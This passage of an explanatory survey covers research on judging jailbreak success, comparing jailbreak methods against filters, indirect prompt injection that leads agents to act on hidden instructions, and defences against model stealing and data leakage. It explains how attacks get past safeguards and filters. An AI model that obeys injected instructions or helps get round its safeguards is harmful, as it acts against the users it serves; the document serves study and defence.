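Each model produced 107,250 answers, too many to read by hand, so the team used ChatGLM, one of the six models tested, to check whether each answer addressed the question. Refusals and general descriptions did not count. On 400 hand-labelled answers, ChatGLM was right 61 percent of the time at first, and 90 percent once its instructions included 15 worked examples. An error of that size hardly matters when a rate jumps from 0.7 to 63 percent, but it makes ranking prompts that score 95 and 98 percent pointless.

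In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that the field exaggerated how well jailbreaks work, because its tests often counted useless answers as harmful. Some tests only searched for phrases of refusal, so a nonsensical answer without those phrases counted as a successful jailbreak. This criticism applies less to the CISPA study, which required an actual answer. But Souly and colleagues also faulted the study for yes-or-no verdicts, which ignore how useful an answer is, and for including questions that nobody could answer. One question asked whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any symptoms. They still took about 10 percent of their own 313 test questions from the CISPA set.

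Their method gives a refusal a score of 0. For other answers, a language model rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. With *r* = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise,

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*) / 2.

People rated 1,361 answers on the same scale for comparison. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for the new method.

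Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks make models less capable. When they added jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, GPT-4o's scores tended to fall most with the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals. Such jailbreaks also made a model without safety training give worse answers to harmful questions. Counting refusals therefore overstates how well jailbreaks work, especially those that look strongest. The models were still far from safe, because an attacker who tried 37 jailbreaks and kept the best answer to each question would have got a nearly perfect score on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1.

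CISPA researchers then built a stricter judge of their own. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, split a harmful request into at most five sub-questions and give each a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. Language models remove irrelevant sentences from the answer, match the rest to the sub-questions and give each sub-question a score *s* between 0 and 1. The total is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

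A total of 0.25 or less is a failure, 0.75 or more is a full success, and anything in between is a partial success. In one example, a model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a list of baking ingredients, vague assembly steps and nothing about detonation. The scores were 0, 0.25 and 0, with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, for a total of about 0.11. A judge scoring the answer as a whole might have passed it because it was laid out like instructions.

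Chu and colleagues rescored five known attacks with JADES. The success rate of LAA, an automated search for effective prompts, fell from 93 to 69 percent on GPT-3.5 and from 90 to 49 percent on Llama 2, but only from 78 to 72 percent on GPT-4. At most a quarter of the successes were full rather than partial. That share is probably an underestimate, because JADES had rated 48 of 117 full successes as partial when the team checked it against human labels.

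When judging only whether a jailbreak had succeeded or failed, JADES agreed with people on 98.5 percent of 400 answers in its developers' own test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) measured 92.3 percent on the same answers, using a different language model as the judge. JADES still ranked first of six methods, ahead of StrongREJECT at 89.5 percent, but its accuracy depends on the model used.

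The choice of judge can move an attack from first to last place in a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three older or small open models. Translating requests into rarely used languages ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0 percent, when they judged success by searching the answers for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7 percent, when they used a judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. They read 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

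Nguyen and colleagues also showed how much the number of attempts matters. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. When the team made each of 50 harmful requests once, without a jailbreak, Llama 2 complied with none of them. When they made each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to the stricter judge. The CISPA study counted each of its five repetitions separately, so a persistent user could succeed more often than its averages suggest.

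### Later comparisons of jailbreak methods

Shared prompts are only one kind of jailbreak. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods on nine models, using 160 questions in 16 categories. Three popular prompts from a public website succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. One of them reached 100 percent on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model tested, where attacks also had the highest average success rate. A model's age was therefore a poor guide to its safety, and a prompt that one developer had blocked could still work on another's model.

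LAA had the highest average success rate, at 87 percent, but a filter called PromptGuard reduced it to zero. LAA starts from existing jailbreak prompts, so the prompts it produces resemble one another and are easy to recognise. Two other methods, PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to rewrite the request in response to the target model's answers. Their prompts are more varied, and both methods still succeeded more than 15 percent of the time with eight defences in place. PAIR and TAP are therefore the greater concern for a company that runs a filter, although LAA succeeds more often against an unprotected model.

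The rates in this comparison are probably somewhat too high. Mu found that the comparison's method of judging agreed with people noticeably less often than JADES or StrongREJECT did. The comparison also does not show how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would fare, since DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and the 2026 studies of judging used older or smaller models.

### Instructions hidden in outside text

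An indirect prompt injection targets the user, unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them when it reads the text. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi, Mario Fritz and colleagues described the problem in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), soon after companies began connecting chatbots to search engines. In one demonstration, hidden text in a Wikipedia article made a search assistant based on GPT-4 fetch further instructions from elsewhere. In others, they disrupted an assistant's search results and placed an instruction inside an image.

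The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one sequence of text and is trained to follow instructions in that sequence. Database software once had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate input for data. A developer can mark where the page begins and ends, but the model has to interpret those marks along with everything else and may still follow a well-worded instruction on the page.

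Injections are more dangerous in agents than in chatbots because agents can act on what they read. An injection might make a chatbot give a false summary, but it could make an agent with access to a mailbox forward private messages to a stranger. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against this, since forwarding a message is an ordinary task that is wrong here only because the user didn't ask for it.

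Fritz later worked on detecting such attacks with Abdelnabi and others at Microsoft, including Ahmed Salem, who had led the work on ML-Leaks. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) describes how to detect "task drift", a departure from what the user asked for. The team recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before and after it read the outside text. The difference between the two was a strong sign of drift, and it also revealed kinds of injections and jailbreaks that the team had not used to develop the detector. The method requires access to these internal values, so a company that rents a model through an online service cannot use it without the provider's help. It also only raises an alarm, so the system around the model still has to stop the action.

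*ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model itself. A language model turns each word or fragment into a list of numbers, and the list is normally the same whether the word is in an instruction or a document. ASIDE rotates the lists for documents, so the same word gets different numbers in each role. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training, and developers can add it without repeating a model's initial training. The application still has to label each text correctly, and an email may contain both facts to summarise and a request that the user wants carried out.

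Companies now treat the problem as a standard risk. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, and its entry covers instructions hidden in websites and files. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from Microsoft, the security firm Trend Micro and other companies, presents a dataset of attacks from a public contest. Contestants could adapt their attacks during the contest, which makes the data a harder test for a detector than a fixed list of known injections.

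## Protecting models from copying and private data from leaking

A company that sells access to a model also has to prevent model stealing, or model extraction, in which customers train a copy on the model's answers. The copier avoids most of the original's costs, such as collecting data and paying experts to label it. CISPA's researchers have worked on defences against model stealing and on ways to protect the people whose records are in the training data.

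### How close a copy can come

Earlier attacks assumed that the copier knew the type of model or had some of its training data. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) dropped both assumptions. Its copier has black-box access to an image classifier and does not know what the classifier's categories mean. The copier sends the classifier a large set of photographs from any source and records the probabilities it returns. The copier then trains a public network that already recognises everyday objects to reproduce those probabilities.

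The team tried this on four classifiers, sending each one 60,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories. Accuracy is in percent.

| Target model's task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy relative to target | Target's categories also in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8 | 75.4 | 96 | 42 |
| 200 bird species | 76.5 | 68.0 | 89 | 1 |
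| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9 | 66.5 | 89 | 15 |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1 | 47.7 | 82 | 0 |

The bird result is the most surprising, because the copier's photographs showed almost none of the target's bird species. The target's outputs for unrelated pictures were still informative, probably because the probabilities it assigns to each species depend on the shapes and textures it has learned to detect. The eye-disease result is weaker than it seems, because guessing among five equally common grades is right 20 percent of the time. The copy therefore acquired only about 73 percent of the target's advantage over guessing.

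Limiting the information a model returns did little to stop the copying. When the object classifier rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the copy kept 99 percent of its accuracy. When the classifier returned only its top answer, the copy kept between 76 and 84 percent.

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that analyses faces, and their copy was 76 to 82 percent as accurate as the original. The queries cost 30 dollars, not counting the computing time for training the copy or the work of collecting face photographs. The team had no independent test data, so it used the service's own labels for about 5,000 images after checking them by hand.

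A reply, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), examined how realistic the threat was and noted that the copier relies on a public pre-trained network and on a service that always returns the full list of probabilities. According to a later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the reply confirmed that the attack performs well, provided both the target and the copy start from pre-trained networks. Many developers build their models that way, so the condition limits the attack less than it might appear to. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two attacks.

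### Distorting the answers or making them costly

If shortening the answers does not help, an owner can distort them. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) proposed a way to do this that harms copiers far more than other users. A copier's training algorithm uses each answer to calculate which way to adjust the copy's internal values. For every query, the defence looks for slightly altered probabilities that would turn this adjustment as far as possible from its proper direction. The owner limits how far the altered probabilities may depart from the true ones.

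The defence withstood accurate attacks for tens of thousands of queries and raised the copier's error rate by a factor of up to 85. An 85-fold increase is possible only if the copy's error rate was at most about 1.2 percent without the defence, because a higher rate would rise past 100 percent. The typical effect must therefore be smaller.

The defence can make the model less accurate for honest users. In tests reported in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the target model kept its accuracy of 91.56 percent at a mild setting of the defence but fell to 89.45 percent at a stronger one. The defence also makes the probabilities less trustworthy, which matters to a doctor who orders a further test whenever a model is unsure. But a copier can ignore the probabilities and train on the top answers alone. *Black-Box Dissector* presents an attack of this kind, designed to get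 past such defences.

Calibrated proof-of-work, one of the defences that Dziedzic developed in Toronto with Nicolas Papernot and others, leaves the model's answers unchanged but requires the user's computer to solve a puzzle before receiving one. The computer tries one number after another until a scrambling function, applied to the number and a given text, produces an output that starts with *k* zeros in binary. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The model's owner can check the solution in a single step.

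The owner makes the puzzle harder for users whose queries extract more information. To measure this, the owner trains many models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on each query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data and reveals little, whereas a split vote indicates that it reveals more. In the experiments, copiers had to do up to 100 times as much computation, while ordinary users had to do at most twice as much.

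This defence suits an owner whose customers need exact answers and can tolerate a delay. It deters a copier with a laptop more than a company with a data centre, which can pay for the extra computation. A copier whose data closely resembles the target's own would also get easy puzzles, because their queries would look ordinary.

### B4B: a defence for encoders

An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers that other models can use. For example, a shop might send its product photographs to an encoder and train a small classifier on the lists. Encoders are easier to steal than classifiers because each output contains so much information. SimSiam, one of the encoders in the experiments below, returns 2,048 numbers per image. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, including Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2023) bases its defence on a difference in how people use encoders. An honest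 user usually has one task and sends similar images, whose lists lie close together. Someone copying the encoder wants its full abilities and has to send images of every kind.

B4B first estimates how much of the encoder's range each user has seen. It divides the space of possible lists into 4,096 "buckets", using a hashing method that tends to put similar lists into the same bucket. A user's coverage, *c*, is the share of buckets that contain at least one answer the user has received. After 50,000 queries, users with a single ordinary task had reached less than 30 percent of the buckets. A copier sending ImageNet photographs had reached about 80 percent after 100,000 queries.

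In the second step, B4B adds random noise to the answers, and the noise grows with coverage. Its standard deviation is

σ = λ × ((α / λ)^(*c* / β) − 1),

where α is the penalty the owner wants to impose at coverage β, and λ keeps the curve flat at the start. The team chose α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 10⁻⁶. At 30 percent coverage, σ is then about 0.0002, which has no noticeable effect. At 60 percent it is 0.03, and at 76 percent it reaches 0.5, the level at which classifiers trained on the answers did no better than guessing.

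A copier could avoid the noise by opening several accounts and keeping each one's coverage low. The third step changes the lists differently for every account, for instance by shuffling the numbers, inserting constants or applying a random linear map. The change stays the same within an account, so a classifier trained on that account's lists works as before. But lists from two accounts no longer match, so to combine them the copier has to send some of the same images through both accounts and learn how to translate one set of lists into the other.

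The table shows the percentage accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the original encoder or on a stolen copy. Random guessing would get 10 percent.

| User | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | All of CIFAR-10 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Copier with ImageNet photographs | 50,000 | 65.2 | 35.7 |
| Copier with ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | 68.1 | 12.0 |
| Copier with varied web images | 100,000 | 64.9 | 41.0 |
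| Copier with two accounts | 2 × 50,000 | n/a | 39.6 |
| Copier with six accounts | 6 × 16,700 | n/a | 26.6 |

More queries gave the copier a better encoder for CIFAR-10 without the B4B defence, but a worse one with it. Under B4B, splitting 100,000 queries between two accounts more than tripled the copy's accuracy over using one account, though it stayed far below that of an unprotected encoder. Adding more accounts mostly made the copy worse because of the translation between accounts. The copier spent 10,000 queries per account on shared images, so ten accounts would leave none of the 100,000 queries for the actual copying.

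With B4B, honest users lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on the tasks tested. The best earlier method, which added the same amount of noise to everyone's answers, either failed to stop copiers or cut honest users' accuracy by 15 to more than 40 percent. B4B protected some abilities less well than others. On pictures of clothing, a stolen copy still supported 70 percent accuracy, down from 89. The defence also relies on honest users having narrow interests. It would treat a photo archive that indexes pictures of everything as a copier, and someone trying to copy only the encoder's skill with X-rays as an honest user.

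### Why the attacks are hard to compare

How convincing a defence is depends on the attacks researchers have tested it against. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few of the attacks could be fairly compared. They sorted the attacks by what the copier knows: four levels of access to suitable data, three kinds of answer from the target, and whether the copy has the same design as the target. Of the 24 resulting situations, none appeared in more than 11 papers, and a quarter appeared in no papers at all.

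The papers also measured success differently. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy classifies correctly, while fidelity is the share on which the copy and the target give the same answer. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate may agree on only 80 percent of inputs if they are wrong on different ones. A competitor who wants a working product needs accuracy, while someone who wants to study the copy for weaknesses it shares with the original needs fidelity. None of the usual measures appeared in all 47 papers, and many papers did not mention whether the copy started from a pre-trained network, which can make a large difference.

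This criticism also applies to the defences. The "up to 85" for Prediction Poisoning and the "up to 100" for proof-of-work come from different targets, attacks and measures, so an owner cannot conclude that proof-of-work is stronger. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend testing defences against copiers who know a lot about the target, because this shows the worst case. Most existing attacks assume a copier who knows little about the target.

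### Accusations of copying in 2026

Chatbot developers now accuse rivals of model stealing on a scale far beyond these experiments. They usually call it distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies also normally use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI*. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the headline of Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*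 (2026) puts the Alibaba figure at 28 million.

The defences above would have helped little. Prediction Poisoning alters probabilities, but a chatbot returns text. B4B changes each account's answers, which works for lists of numbers, but shuffling the words of a paragraph would make it useless. B4B also tracks how widely a user's questions range. That could carry over to text, but the alleged campaigns averaged only about 670 and 1,160 exchanges per account, too few for any single account to stand out. An owner would have to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together, a problem B4B avoids by making different accounts' answers incompatible. Proof-of-work could in principle apply to text, but the accused companies have plenty of computing power.

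Copiers may not need accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying other people's conversations with a model as harder to stop than direct querying, and a defence that acts on the copier's queries cannot work if the copier sends none. The law may not help much either. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that learning from a chatbot's answers may not infringe copyright, because the answers may not be eligible for it. Anthropic's February complaint cites its terms of service and regional restrictions, which bind customers but do not obviously bind someone who buys the conversations later.

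### What differential privacy guarantees

Someone whose records are in the training data needs a different kind of protection, and here a mathematical guarantee is available. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change what a training procedure produces. Take two datasets *D* and *D*′ that are identical except that *D* includes the person's record and *D*′ does not. Because training involves chance, the procedure *M* can produce many different models from the same data. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs in either order and every set *S* of possible results,

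Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A small ε means the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the resulting model would have been about as likely without that person's data. The term δ allows for a small chance of greater leakage. It should be well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the data, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record satisfies the definition with δ = 1/*n*.

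The inequality directly limits membership inference. Let *S* be all the models for which a test would flag the person's record. If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in *S* is the test's true positive rate. If it was not, that probability is the false positive rate. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the true positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.1, or about 0.27 percent. At the same false positive rate, LiRA found 8.4 percent of members in unprotected models. The limit applies to every possible test, even if the attacker knows all the other records.

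The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Many experiments with language models use ε = 8, for which *e*^ε is about 2,981 and the formula above gives a meaningless limit of 298 percent. Applying the definition to the models for which the test does *not* flag the record gives a second limit,

true positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false positive rate − δ) / *e*^ε,

but that still allows 99.97 percent. Known attacks do far worse against such models, so the training does help in practice. An owner who promises "differential privacy" without stating ε has promised very little, though.

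### Individual privacy levels

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD. At each training step, the algorithm computes how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a set size and adds random noise to the total. No record can then have much influence, but the noise lowers the model's accuracy.

When everyone shares one ε, it must be low enough for the most cautious person, which adds more noise than is needed for people who would accept less protection. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 giving each person their own ε. Their version of DP-SGD either uses the records of less cautious people more often in training or lets those records change the model more. Models trained this way were more accurate than models trained with the strictest ε for everyone. In the membership test above, the true positive rate is at most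 0.27 percent for a patient with ε = 1 and at most 2 percent for one with ε = 3.

Few patients can judge what ε = 3 means when choosing their privacy level, and a hospital that wants an accurate model has a reason to nudge them towards higher values. The hospital would also have to keep the chosen levels secret, because they could reveal who has a stigmatised illness if those patients are the ones who ask for the strictest protection.

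### Adapting language models to private data

Most organisations adapt an existing language model rather than train one from scratch, often by putting a few examples into the prompt, such as doctors' notes with the correct diagnosis. Haonan Duan, Dziedzic, Papernot and Boenisch showed in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that membership inference works on these examples too, and they developed two ways to learn prompts with differential privacy.

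PromptDPSGD is for models whose internal values are accessible. It places a "soft prompt", a list of adjustable numbers, in front of the user's text and trains only those numbers with DP-SGD.

PromptPATE needs only black-box access to the model. The data owner divides the private examples among many prompts, so that each example appears in just one. The model classifies a set of public, unlabelled texts once with each prompt, and each answer counts as a vote. The owner adds random noise to the vote counts and takes the winning label for each text. Since one private example can change at most one vote per text, the noise hides its influence. The labelled public texts then become the examples in the prompt that users can query. With GPT-3, this prompt classified 92.7 percent of film-review sentences correctly as positive or negative, compared with 95.2 percent without privacy protection. The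 privacy guarantee was strong, with ε = 0.147 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The method requires suitable public texts, and voting works much better for short labels than for free text.

The guarantee protects the examples from people who use the finished prompt, but not from the company that runs the model, which receives all the private prompts during the voting. Vincent Hanke, Tom Blanchard and others at CISPA, including Boenisch, Backes and Dziedzic, examined this problem in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations and Outperform their Closed Alternatives* (2024). They compared four methods for closed models, which customers can reach only through the provider, with three that train an open model on the data owner's computers. The four included the lab's own PromptPATE.

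The comparison covered several models, privacy levels and tasks, including text classification and generation. Three of the four methods for closed models exposed large parts of the private training data to the provider. The fourth avoided this only by using an open model locally to prepare the prompt. All four also exposed users' later queries to the provider. Although the closed models were generally more capable, the open models gave better results at the same level of differential privacy and cost less to adapt and query. The open models probably performed better because training can adjust their internal values, while the methods for closed models have to fit the information from the private data into a prompt.

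The word "current" in the title matters because the methods and prices date from 2024 or earlier, and a new method for closed models could change the ranking. The privacy argument also depends on whom the data owner distrusts. A hospital that already stores its records with the same cloud company may accept a contract that forbids the company to keep or read the prompts. Such a contract gives no mathematical guarantee, and it would not change the results on accuracy and cost. For a hospital without the staff or hardware to run a model, the local option may cost more than the comparison suggests.

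In 2025, the lab sought a compromise with POST, a method for transferring soft prompts. The provider derives a small model from its large one and gives it to the data owner, who trains a soft prompt on it locally, with differential privacy if desired. The provider then uses public data to convert the prompt for the large model. The provider never receives the training records, but it has to cooperate and still sees the questions users send to the large model.

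*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026), also from the lab, tested how well private adaptation protects data against real attacks. Bartłomiej Marek, Lorenzo Rossi and colleagues found that models with the same privacy guarantee (ε) leaked different amounts. The risk was higher when the private data resembled the model's initial training text, even if no records appeared in both. The guarantee limits only what the adaptation adds, so a hospital can follow the procedure correctly and the model can still reveal patient details it had already learned from the web.

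Boenisch is working on this gap with a Starting Grant of about 1.5 million euros over five years from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU. In *Protecting Against Data Leaks in Large AI Models*, Theobald (2025) says the project aims to guarantee privacy throughout a model's life cycle, including initial training, without the large losses in quality that earlier methods caused at that stage. Boenisch also plans audits that translate an attack's success rate into a risk under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This would express ε in terms that regulators could use.

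Dziedzic received a grant of the same size in November 2026, seven weeks after Backes left the centre. The European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) lists CISPA as the host institution at the time of application. The project, DataProvenance4GenAI, will investigate where the data in generative models comes from and where it goes. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *ERC Starting Grant for Adam Dziedzic* (2026) describes two main lines of work. One combines many weak signs that a model was trained on certain data into evidence with statistical guarantees, as dataset inference does. The other develops faint marks for texts and images. These marks should remain detectable in the outputs of any model trained on the marked texts or images.

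If a chatbot's answers carried such marks, its developer could also look for traces of them in a rival's model, even if the rival had bought the conversations from someone else. The marks would not prevent copying, and they would have to survive a rival's attempts to remove them by paraphrasing the answers before training.
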